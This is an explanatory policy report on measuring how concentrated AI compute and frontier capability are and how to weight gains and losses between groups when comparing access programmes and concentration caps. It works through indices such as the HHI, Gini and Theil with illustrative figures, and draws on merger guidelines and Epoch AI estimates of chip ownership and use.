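# Comparing policies that change who controls AI compute and frontier capability: measures of concentration and distributive weights

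## What is being compared, and what does it mean to weight it?

Advanced AI models run on specialised chips, and a handful of companies own most of them. A government can buy computing capacity and give it to universities, small firms and public bodies that could not afford their own, cap how much the largest holders may have, or leave the matter to the market. Each option leaves some people better off and others worse off than the alternatives would. Choosing between them on the merits requires knowing who holds what and who gains or loses when that changes, and deciding how much a gain to one person should count against a loss to another.

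Both interventions exist at least as proposals. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes a California bill, SB-53, that proposed a public reserve of AI computing power called CalCompute. Caps are further from practice. The review *LLM Harms* (2025) reports that some antitrust scholars argue for "compute quotas", modelled on the limits telecoms regulators place on how much radio spectrum one operator may hold.

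Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Frontier capability means what the most capable current models can do, so what counts as frontier changes over time. Concentration is the degree to which a few holders have most of something. A concentration limit is a policy that restricts how much compute or capability one firm, country or project may hold. An access programme is a policy that gives compute or model access to people or organisations that would otherwise have little or none. Some policies don't fit neatly into either category. Under staged access, for instance, a developer releases a capability first to selected users, such as defenders of computer networks, and to everyone else later or never.

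Access programmes also differ in what they provide. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Money is the most flexible for the recipient, but they point out that it may do little for a country that wants a say in how AI develops. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) stresses that compute is rivalrous, meaning that an hour of chip time that goes to one user cannot go to another. Somebody therefore has to decide who gets it, both inside and outside public programmes.

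### Ownership, use, access and control

The phrase "who controls AI" covers at least four questions, which can have quite different answers: who owns the chips, who uses them, who has access to the models, and who has the right to decide how models are built and used.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses far more AI hardware than it owns. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. By the median estimates, it was the third-largest user among the five laboratories compared, behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it owned very little of this hardware and, like OpenAI, rented from cloud companies. It would therefore hardly appear on a list of chip owners, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* carries a warning that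 it tracks ownership, not usage. For Google and Meta, ownership figures overstate what their frontier laboratories use, because the laboratories get only part of the parent companies' large fleets.

Now suppose that a laboratory that rents its chips offers a free model on its website. A student can use the model without owning or renting any chips, but has no right to decide what happens to it. The laboratory can alter the model, start charging for it, or withdraw it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that people who use a model through its provider's servers avoid the cost of running it, but may have little control over updates and rely on access that the provider controls.

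A model with open weights is different, because anyone with enough compute can download its numerical parameters and run it. The maker cannot recall copies people already have. But as with earlier technologies, formal access does not guarantee effective use. The student still needs chips and the skill to use them, and Sharp and colleagues note that this gives better-resourced users the advantage.

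These distinctions change what a policy does. A cap on chip ownership would bind the large cloud companies and leave Anthropic free to rent from more of them, whereas a cap on chip use would bind Anthropic directly. Vouchers for cloud time would widen use, but the money would go to the existing owners. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that public compute programmes could entrench the market's existing concentration, and vouchers are one way this could happen.

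### The steps of a comparison

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supplies most of the method. What a policy about control adds is a record of holdings, which comes between the policy and its effects on people. The steps are then these:

1. Describe the baseline, meaning what would happen without the policy.
2. Work out how the policy changes who owns, uses, has access to or controls what.
3. Estimate what that change does to people.
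4. Multiply each gain or loss by a weight for the person or group it falls on.
5. Add up the results and compare the totals.

The baseline is a forecast, and forecasting is difficult in this field. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew roughly seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, so the industry would be different by the time a cap designed around today's holdings took effect. Access may also spread without intervention. Clare and colleagues list this as one objection to benefit sharing, because if prices keep falling and companies seek new users, a programme may pay for access that people would have had anyway.

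Concentration matters for four reasons, all of which concern its effects on people. First, a few suppliers can charge more, and may innovate less, than many competing ones would. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) build a model in which displaced workers can lose twice, through lower real wages when AI is cheap and again if market power raises its price. Second, the benefits may reach rich people and rich countries first, and poorer ones late or not at all. The third reason is domination. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others, and a person can object to living under such power even if services get cheaper. The fourth is catastrophe, which can arise from concentration, if a small group uses AI to disempower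 most people irreversibly, or from spread, if a dangerous capability reaches somebody who will use it. The catastrophe term in a comparison is the part that counts a policy's effect on the probability of a very large loss.

These reasons do not all concern the same holdings. A programme that gives millions of people free accounts may be exactly what somebody worried about unequal benefits wants, but it may not reassure somebody worried about domination, who will look first at the right to decide.

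To see what the weights do, suppose a country has a better-off group and a worse-off group of equal size. Public compute mostly helps researchers and founders, who are well paid. The cap lowers the price of services that the worse-off group uses, at some cost to shareholders. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year relative to the baseline.

| Policy | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Plain sum | Sum with a weight of 2 on the worse-off group |
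|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | +70 | +10 | 80 | 90 |
| Cap on largest holders | −10 | +70 | 60 | 130 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Public compute has the higher plain sum, but the cap scores higher once the weights are applied. The order flips at a weight of 4/3, where both policies score about 83, so two people who agree on every estimate can still disagree about the policy. Weighting does not correct a bad estimate. If the cap slowed development and the worse-off group lost 20 instead of gaining 70, the cap would score below doing nothing at any positive weight.

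The plain sum also contains a judgement about distribution. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that taking an unweighted average of people's utilities, which gives everyone a weight of one, is a choice about how much each person's gains count, even if no one makes it deliberately.

An index of concentration belongs to the second step. It reduces a long list of holdings to one number, and that number can change without anybody gaining. If a government scrapped half the chips of an owner with 70 percent of the total, the usual indices would fall, but nobody else would have more chips. People can also gain while an index stays almost the same. A public programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have less than one percent of the compute that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, so it would barely change an index of world compute. Yet it could determine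 which experiments a university group with no chips can run.

Equalising one kind of holding can even make access less equal. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models a person's share of a scarce good as depending partly on purchasing power and partly on ownership of a scarce asset. If the two count equally, a person with 70 percent of the purchasing power and 30 percent of the asset gets half of the good, and a second person with the reverse gets the other half. If the asset is then divided equally, the first person's share rises to 60 percent and the second's falls to 40, although asset ownership is now perfectly equal by any index. Song wrote the paper with extensive AI help and states that its proofs still need a final human check, so it is weak support for any general claim about AI, though the arithmetic of the two-person case is easy to verify.

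So a fall in a concentration index is a reason to look for benefits at the third step. Someone who thinks dispersed power is good in itself can count that as a benefit there too, but then has to say how much it is worth and to whom.

### Weights on people and weights on measurements

A distributive weight is the number by which a gain or loss to a person or group is multiplied before gains and losses are added up. The usual argument for such weights is that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, as Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains, so a sum of unweighted dollars understates how much gains and losses matter to people on low incomes. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, distinguish this correction from a further weight for equity, which reflects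 the view that a benefit to a disadvantaged person counts for more even after the correction. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

An indicator weight is different from a distributive weight, despite the similar name. It sets how much one measurement contributes to a composite index. For example, a ministry's index of AI concentration might draw 40 percent of its score from chip ownership, 40 percent from chip use and 20 percent from model access. Those percentages would stay the same if every chip in the country moved from the poor to the rich.

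Weights on the criteria for judging a policy work in much the same way, and researchers have already used them to assess AI policy. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) scores packages of measures on how far they reduce harm, what they cost, and how well they match participants' preferences. With equal weights on the three criteria, the recommended package tended to contain only one or two measures of low to moderate cost. With half the weight on harm and a quarter on each of the others, the method achieved a similar reduction in harm to a run that considered harm alone, but with far fewer measures. The weights affected the result, but they are not distributive weights, because giving harm twice the weight of each other criterion does not specify whose harm it is.

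### How far the published work goes

Researchers have applied concentration indices to AI several times. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) computes them for a network of organisations and reports a Gini coefficient of 0.881 for the 740 in compute and hardware. The coefficient runs from 0, when all shares are equal, towards 1, when one holder has everything. The paper's figures describe organisations' places in a supply network, not their chip holdings. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the holders' shares, and compares the results with the threshold in American merger guidelines.

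Distributive weights have a much longer history, mostly in connection with income. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* calls them a long-standing option but concedes that their values are hard to choose. Some recent work derives them from wellbeing instead. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 people in the United Kingdom and found that the median respondent valued a one-unit improvement for the least satisfied about twice as much as one for the most satisfied.

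Eleven literature searches, eight of a large preprint archive and three of the open web, turned up no work that puts distributive weights on people according to what they gain or lose in AI compute or model access. The question itself is familiar, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to allocate public compute fairly between users as an unsolved problem.

The closest work is on managing shared computers. In *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) study how British research clusters decide whose job runs next. The scheduling software ranks jobs by a weighted score, whose factors include the job's waiting time, size and service tier, and its owner's recent usage. In simulations of a busy cluster, they found no setting of these weights that was best on every measure. Delay affected accounts more unequally under the setting with the shortest average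 wait, 342 minutes, than under one with an average wait of about 380 minutes. They conclude that choosing the weights is a policy decision, and the operators and officials they interviewed had no agreed meaning of "fair". However, the weights apply to features of the job, such as its age or size, and don't account for its owner's circumstances or how the result would affect anyone else.

Other work comes close. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) puts welfare weights on people, but uses them to decide whose preferences a model should learn from. *Computable Fairness* (2026) allocates AI resources using one weight between efficiency and fairness, together with a target for the largest share, which is closer to a concentration limit than to a judgement about who is worse off.

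Economists who study taxation have also written about AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) looks for taxes that would leave no group of workers worse off from its adoption, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) examines whether governments should tax or subsidise AI capital, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reviews taxes on compute among other measures. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, assess taxes on compute alongside sovereign wealth funds. These papers are about how to tax AI and share the proceeds, which can be done without changing who controls the chips or makes the decisions. Eleven searches found no published work that multiplies a change in someone's access to compute by a distributive weight, but they may have missed some. Such work seems most likely to appear in this literature,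 since optimal-tax analysis commonly puts weights on people before it computes a tax. Until any is found, anyone who does this is combining two published methods without a published precedent.

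## Which index of concentration should be used?

Suppose that five companies own all the AI chips in a country, with shares of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent. A policy then moves 10 percentage points from the largest owner to twenty organisations that had no chips, giving each 0.5 percent. Some standard indices of concentration fall, while others more than double unless the analyst included the twenty newcomers, with shares of zero, in the calculation before the policy.

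### What the indices respond to

In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of holders and $s_i$ is holder $i$'s share, written as a fraction, so the shares add up to 1.

The share of the top $k$ holders is the sum of the $k$ largest shares. It ranges from $k/n$, when everybody holds the same amount, to 1. In the example, the top-three share falls from 80 to 70 percent. This index changes only when holdings move between the top $k$ and everyone else, so it doesn't reflect how holdings are divided within either group. Five owners with 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent also have a top-three share of 80 percent, although the largest is in a far stronger position than the largest owner in the example.

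In symbols, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

With shares in percent, the HHI runs from $10{,}000/n$ for $n$ equal holders to 10,000 for a monopoly. The five owners start at 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650, and the policy lowers the figure to 1,955. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of holders, the number of equal holders that would produce the same index. The policy raises this number from 3.8 to 5.1, which most people will find easier to picture than a drop of 695 points.

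The HHI is a poor guide to how widely small holdings have spread, because squaring the shares makes large holders account for nearly all of the total. The twenty newcomers together contribute 5 of the 1,955 points. If the policy had divided the same 10 percent among two thousand organisations, the HHI would have been 1,950.

The Gini coefficient compares every holder with every other:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\sum_j |s_i - s_j|$$

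The Gini is the average gap between the holdings of two holders drawn at random, divided by twice the average holding. Its highest possible value for $n$ holders is $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.8 for five holders and 0.96 for twenty-five. A small transfer from one holder to a poorer one lowers the Gini in proportion to the number of places between them in the ranking, whatever the size of their holdings. When there are a few very large holders and many small ones, most of those places are among the small holders.

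The Theil index and the mean log deviation both start from the ratio between each holder's share and an equal share, $1/n$:

$$T = \sum_i s_i \ln(n s_i) \qquad\qquad L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\frac{1}{n s_i}$$

The Theil index ($T$) and the mean log deviation ($L$) differ in how they average these ratios. $T$ weights each ratio by the size of the holding, so it is most sensitive to large holders. $L$ weights every holder equally, and holders with very little affect it most because the logarithm grows without limit as a share approaches zero. Both indices are 0 when all holdings are equal. $T$ cannot exceed $\ln n$, which is about 1.6 for five holders and 3.2 for twenty-five, while $L$ has no upper limit.

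Choosing an index therefore means choosing which part of the distribution matters most. The Atkinson index, which is closely related to distributive weights, has a parameter that makes this choice explicit.

### Fixing the population first

The table gives every index for the invented policy. The two "before" columns describe the same allocation of chips and differ only in whether the analyst counts the twenty organisations that own no chips.

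| Index | Before, counting the 5 owners | Before, counting all 25 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-three share | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| HHI | 2,650 | 2,650 | 1,955 |
| Effective number of holders | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Theil index | 0.15 | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Mean log deviation | 0.15 | undefined | 1.38 |

Giving chips to twenty organisations without any lowers the Gini from 0.86 to 0.74 if all twenty-five organisations are counted throughout. If an analyst counts only current holders, the Gini rises from 0.30 to 0.74 because twenty very small holders enter the calculation, and the analyst might conclude that the policy made the country much less equal. The top-three share and the HHI don't have this problem, because an organisation with no chips adds nothing to a sum of shares or squared shares.

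So the analyst has to choose the population before computing anything, and keep it the same before and after the policy. It can be hard to decide whom to include, such as whether to count every university in the country or only those with a computer science department. Adding people or organisations that hold nothing always pushes the Gini towards 1. If a population grows from $n$ to $N$ in this way, the new Gini is $1 - (n/N)(1 - G)$. With a thousand organisations in the population, the same policy lowers the Gini from 0.9965 to 0.9936, a change that most people would dismiss as noise, even though the twenty newcomers have exactly what they had in the smaller calculation.

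The Theil index helps here, because it splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. If group $g$ has a share $S_g$ of the chips, a share $P_g$ of the population and an internal Theil index $T_g$, then

$$T = \sum_g S_g \ln\frac{S_g}{P_g} + \sum_g S_g T_g$$

With the five original owners as one group and the twenty newcomers as the other, the gap between the groups accounts for 1.61 of the total of 1.76 before the policy. After the policy, it accounts for 1.15. This narrowing explains almost nine tenths of the fall in the total, and the rest comes from the largest owner moving closer to the other four. The mean log deviation splits in a similar way, with population shares as the weights.

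The indices can diverge just as widely on real data. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examines a blockchain network on which people supply and evaluate AI models, and where influence depends on "stake", the tokens a participant has committed. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, but their data come from the network's own records, covering 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 2025. Across the network's 64 sub-markets, the Gini for stake averaged 0.98, and the top 1 percent of wallets held an average of 85 percent of the stake. The average HHI was 0.14, or about 1,400 on the scale up to 10,000, which is below the threshold for "highly concentrated" in American merger guidelines. The indices differ because many wallets with almost no stake bring the Gini close to its maximum but barely affect the HHI.

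Wallets are also an imperfect unit, since one person can have several. The same problem arises with chips. Suppose the twenty newcomers in the example all use a single public programme, which owns the chips and can withdraw access. An analyst interested in control would then count one new holder with 10 percent. The HHI would be 2,050 instead of 1,955, and the Gini among holders would fall from 0.30 to 0.25 instead of rising to 0.74.

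A public programme is also more likely to buy new chips than to take them from a company. If it buys the same quantity for the twenty newcomers and the five owners keep what they have, the HHI falls only to 2,194 and the Gini for all twenty-five to 0.76. The newcomers have as many chips as under the transfer, but the improvement in every index is smaller because each is calculated from shares, whatever the total.

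### Holders with nothing

The mean log deviation is undefined if anyone in the population holds nothing, because the formula then divides by zero. In most economic applications this is a minor problem affecting a few observations, but for AI compute it affects much of the population, since many countries have no significant stock of frontier AI chips and most people own none.

One response is to leave out organisations with nothing, but this excludes those an access programme is meant to help. In the example, it makes the mean log deviation rise from 0.15 to 1.38 when they receive something. Another is to replace each zero with a tiny amount, but the result then depends heavily on the amount chosen. If the analyst enters 0.01 percent for each of the twenty organisations, the mean log deviation before the policy is 4.5. With 0.0001 percent, it is 8.2. No organisation could do anything with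 either amount, but the policy appears more than twice as effective in the second case.

Despite this, *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) applies the index to the distribution of supercomputers between countries from 1995 to 2024, both by number of systems and by calculating capacity. Its data come from the Top500 list of the world's most powerful known machines. Most countries have no machine on that list in a given year, so any mean log deviation based on it has to leave them out or give them a stand-in value. If they are left out until they acquire a machine, a poor country's first small supercomputer can raise measured inequality.

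The Gini and Theil indices are both defined even when some holders have nothing. The Theil index needs the convention that these holders contribute zero, which is sound because $s \ln s$ approaches zero as $s$ does. With any index, it helps to report separately how many people or countries have nothing.

### Counting countries or their inhabitants

An index of inequality between countries can count each country once or count it in proportion to its inhabitants. The Theil index takes either form. Writing $p_i$ for country $i$'s share of world population, the weighted version is

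$$T = \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

and setting every $p_i$ to $1/n$ gives back the unweighted one.

The two methods can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose the world has two countries, one with 10 million inhabitants and one with 90 million, and each has half of the compute. The Gini is 0 if countries count equally, but 0.4 if inhabitants do, because a tenth of the people have half of the compute. A treaty that redistributed the compute in proportion to population, leaving the small country with a tenth, would lower the Gini by inhabitants to 0 and raise the Gini by countries to 0.4.

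Weighting countries by population is appropriate if the concern is how much people benefit, assuming that a country's inhabitants share in what its chips produce. It assigns everyone in the country the national average, so a single company's data centre in a country of 200 million counts as a small holding for each inhabitant. Counting countries equally makes more sense if the worry is that some governments will depend on others, because a small state can be as exposed as a large one.

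Grouping countries raises a similar issue. Bianchini and colleagues rank the 27 members of the European Union (EU) as one bloc alongside individual countries, and find that the bloc is highly competitive in research that combines AI with supercomputing. Treating the EU as one bloc is informative if its members share their supercomputers, but an index that does so leaves out any inequality between members such as Germany and Bulgaria.

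### Drawing the boundary of the market

Shares also depend on what is counted. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units of compute in the five-owner example are recent chips, of which the largest owner has 30 and the second-largest has 10. The largest owner's other 10 units are old, and it gives those to the twenty newcomers. For all chips, the HHI falls from 2,650 to 1,955 as before. For recent chips, it stays at 6,250.

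A third boundary would include only training clusters, meaning sets of chips connected closely enough to train one large model. If training a frontier model takes 20 units in one place, only the two largest owners can have such a cluster, both before and after the policy. The newcomers' chips, even if they are new, have no effect on this market.

Converting everything to H100-equivalents is not enough, because scattered old chips can substitute for a modern cluster in some jobs but not others. A university can often run an existing open-weights model on older hardware, but a company cannot train a frontier model on it. Competition authorities face the same problem when they define a market, and they address it by asking what buyers could realistically switch to.

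Bianchini and colleagues report that the divide between countries is even starker for systems built for AI than for supercomputers generally, so an index computed over all supercomputers would understate the concentration of the machines that matter most for frontier models. But a narrow boundary can make almost anything look like a monopoly, so it is worth computing the index for at least two boundaries and checking whether the policy lowers it under both.

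### The thresholds in merger guidelines

Of these indices, only the HHI has widely known official thresholds, which come from merger control. When two firms with shares $a$ and $b$ merge, the HHI rises by $2ab$, the amount by which $(a+b)^2$ exceeds $a^2 + b^2$. Authorities consider both this rise and the level after the merger.

US antitrust agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100, to a level above 1,800, according to Locke Lord's *The Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department Release Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. The merging firms can try to rebut this presumption. The 2010 guidelines had applied it only when the HHI rose by more than 200, to a level above 2,500. The 1,800 threshold was also used from 1982 to 2010, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. The National Law Review describes a second presumption,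 which covers mergers that produce a combined share of 30 percent and raise the HHI by more than 100. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still presents the 2023 guidelines as current.

European thresholds mark out mergers that are unlikely to cause concern. Under the European Commission's 2004 guidelines for mergers between competitors, these are mergers that leave the HHI

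- below 1,000,
- between 1,000 and 2,000, with a rise of less than 250, or
- above 2,000, with a rise of less than 150.

A combined market share of no more than 25 percent separately indicates that the merger is acceptable. According to an account of the guidelines on the US Department of Justice website, the HHI and its increase are first indications of a change in competitive pressure, but special circumstances can override these indications.

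These figures may soon be out of date. The European Commission (2026) published draft replacements on 30 April 2026 and planned to finish its review in the fourth quarter. The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* reports that adoption is imminent. The draft keeps the thresholds of 1,000 and 2,000, but according to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*, it drops the category for markets above 2,000 and treats a rise below 150 as unlikely to be a problem if the combined share is below 50 percent. A combined share below 25 percent would also be sufficient on its own. Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* adds that the same thresholds would apply to all types of merger, including those between firms at different stages of a supply chain. Those mergers currently have a separate test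 of a 30 percent share and an HHI below 2,000.

The American and European tests can give different results for the same merger. Suppose that, before the policy, the two owners with 10 percent each want to merge. The HHI would rise by 200, to 2,850, so the American agencies would presume harm. In Europe, the combined share of 20 percent would count in the merger's favour under both the 2004 guidelines and the draft.

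All of these thresholds are meant to detect market power. American guidelines from 1982 onwards described their aim in those terms, although the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the July 2023 draft referred more generally to harm to competition. The European Commission wants to prevent one or a few companies from accumulating market power, which could lead to higher prices, lower quality or less choice. This purpose limits how the thresholds can be applied to compute in three ways.

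The thresholds apply to mergers, so an HHI of 2,650 does not breach any limit by itself. They would not cover a company that reached 60 percent of the market by building data centres. They are also meant for markets in which firms sell to customers. The owners of much of the world's AI compute use it themselves, so an HHI of chip holdings does not measure concentration of sales. The choice of 1,800 over 2,500 is a matter of enforcement policy, and nothing changes in a market when its HHI passes either number.

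The tests can also miss gradual change. After the policy in the example, the largest owner has 30 percent. If it buys one of the newcomers, the HHI rises by 2 × 30 × 0.5 = 30 points. If it then buys the other nineteen one at a time, no purchase adds more than 39.5 points. Each purchase is below the thresholds for the American presumptions and within the European ranges, but together they return the HHI to 2,650 and undo the policy.

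Authorities can look beyond the thresholds when they assess a merger. National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld a ban on a hotel-booking platform's purchase of a flight-booking company. The purchase would have added less than 1 percent to the buyer's market share, but the court accepted that it could entrench a dominant position. Evidence of entrenchment has to come from sources other than the index.

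### Matching the index to the worry

The HHI and the change in it are the natural choice for assessing market power. The HHI should use shares of something customers buy, such as rented cloud capacity, in a market defined by what they could switch to. The effective number of holders helps explain the result.

Measuring exclusion requires an index over a fixed population that includes organisations with no compute. The Gini can be calculated this way but can still mislead. If the five original owners evened out their holdings at 20 percent each, the Gini for all twenty-five organisations would fall from 0.86 to 0.80, even though no excluded organisation gained any compute. The between-group part of the Theil index would correctly stay at 1.61. A count of the organisations that have less compute than they need is better still. If a useful experiment takes 1 percent of the country's compute,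 all twenty newcomers fall below that threshold both before and after the policy, although every index defined for the full population has improved.

The HHI is worst at detecting dominance by one actor. A market in which one owner has 51 percent and forty-nine others have 1 percent each has an HHI of 2,601 + 49 = 2,650, the same as the five-owner market in which nobody has a majority. The largest owner's share distinguishes the two. The European draft uses market shares this way, and National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) lists its bands, including "high" from 40 percent and "very high" from 50. By those bands, the policy would move the largest owner from "high" to "material".

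Another useful measure is the smallest number of holders who together have a majority. In the example, that number is two both before the policy, when two holders have 65 percent between them, and after it, when two have 55 percent. Lui and Sun find that in over half of Bittensor's sub-markets, fewer than 1 percent of the wallets could together control 51 percent of the stake. A majority matters there because stake carries votes, which chips do not. For compute, a more relevant threshold might be the amount needed to train a model that nobody else can match. Where control depends on formal votes, as on a company's board, voting-power indices measure it more directly than any index of holdings.

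## How concentrated are AI compute and frontier capability today?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Use of compute is less concentrated than ownership because the owners rent much of it out. Compute is distributed far more unequally between countries than between companies. Frontier capability has no comparable index, only estimates of how far the best open-weights models trail the best closed ones.

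### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because installation takes time. The running total was equivalent to about 16 million H100s if chips start running three months after sale, or about 12 million if they start six months after.

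Google was the largest owner, with roughly a quarter of the total. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to TPUs, the AI chips the company designs for itself, which make up about three quarters of its fleet. Meta had a little over a tenth of the total.

These shares are enough for a rough HHI. If Google has 25 percent and Meta 11, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together have 35 percent. The five companies contribute about 1,150 points if the last three are equal, and about 1,470 if Microsoft is as large as Google and Oracle has almost nothing. The other 29 percent adds at most 145 points if no other owner has more than 5 percent. So the HHI is probably between 1,150 and 1,620, the same as for six to nine equal owners. The American merger threshold is 1,800, though it is meant for markets with customers.

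Other owners' share of world compute fell from 37 to 29 percent, but the amount they held more than doubled between early 2024 and the end of 2025, because world compute roughly tripled during 2025 alone. Someone worried about exclusion might call this growth progress, while someone worried about domination would point to the falling share.

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them by dividing each chip maker's sales among the buyers. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, regularly discloses that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them buys. Epoch AI relies for that on outside analysts such as the research firm Omdia, which estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's leading AI chips, Meta 224,000 and Oracle 125,000.

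Epoch AI then checks the analysts' figures against the companies' capital spending on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, even though Meta was expanding its AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of the share to about 13 percent. There is less evidence on Oracle, with only one outside estimate for 2024. Epoch AI assigns all the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves to the company that designed them.

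A simulation combines these uncertain inputs many times to produce a range for each owner. Google's 90 percent interval runs from 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents. Part of the uncertainty is about the total number of chips, which shifts every owner's estimate in the same direction, so two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly certain which has more compute.

An earlier edition of Epoch AI's data put the five companies' share at about two thirds, up from about 60 percent. Both editions show a rise, but the revision is about half the size of the rise, so a change of one or two points between editions means little. There is also some evidence that the trend has slowed. In the quarter to January 2026, the five companies accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but the four other than Meta had already reached about half earlier in 2025. Nvidia reported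 that its other customers were leading the growth.

### What the ownership figures leave out

Epoch AI defines ownership informally. It assigns chips to the company that appears to control them, even if a developer or outside investor owns part of the data centre. Rented chips count towards the cloud company that provides them. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, but that capacity counts towards the smaller companies, so the figures understate how much compute Microsoft can allocate.

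The 29 percent outside the five companies includes very different holders. Chinese companies form a single category, and the standard figures leave out chips smuggled past American export controls. SpaceXAI, the laboratory formerly called xAI, has an estimate of its own. Most of the rest falls under "Other", for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown. It includes:

- smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, the largest of which is CoreWeave, with 850 megawatts of active capacity
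- businesses that buy chips to train or run their own models
- research bodies such as the American national laboratories
- projects that governments outside the United States support, which made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies appear to own most of them.

The share of "Other" rises by the same amount whether a public programme gives a hundred universities their first chips or CoreWeave buys those chips, so it cannot distinguish between these outcomes. The data are good enough to calculate a top-five share and a rough HHI, but not a Gini coefficient or the number of organisations with no chips. Assessing an access programme requires a separate survey of its intended users.

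### Who uses the compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so their compute has to be estimated separately. The table combines estimates for five leading laboratories that Epoch AI published in September 2026 with earlier figures from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Quantities are in millions of H100-equivalents, and the last column is based on an assumed 16 million in operation worldwide.

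| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Share of world, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 1.46 | 6.13 | | 38% |

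Frontier laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If a longer installation delay meant that only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, the laboratories' estimated total of 6.13 million would be 51 percent. But the same delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, which are based on chips their parent companies had bought, so the share would be close to half. Much of the remaining compute runs advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

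The five laboratories' compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. Measured against all chips sold, their share rose from about 22 to 31 percent. This is the change that matters most here, and an HHI calculated over the five laboratories alone barely shows it. Because all five grew quickly, that HHI rose only from about 2,190 at the end of 2024 to 2,220 a year later, close to the minimum of 2,000 for five holders.

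When shares are measured across all users, the five contribute only about 330 points to the HHI. If no other user has more than 6 percent, the total is below 700, less than half the upper estimate for ownership. These figures treat Google DeepMind and Google's advertising business as separate users. Counting all of Google as one user would give a higher HHI.

The estimate for OpenAI is better supported than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The Anthropic estimate is based on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity,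 yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year, or an error in the memo could explain the gap.

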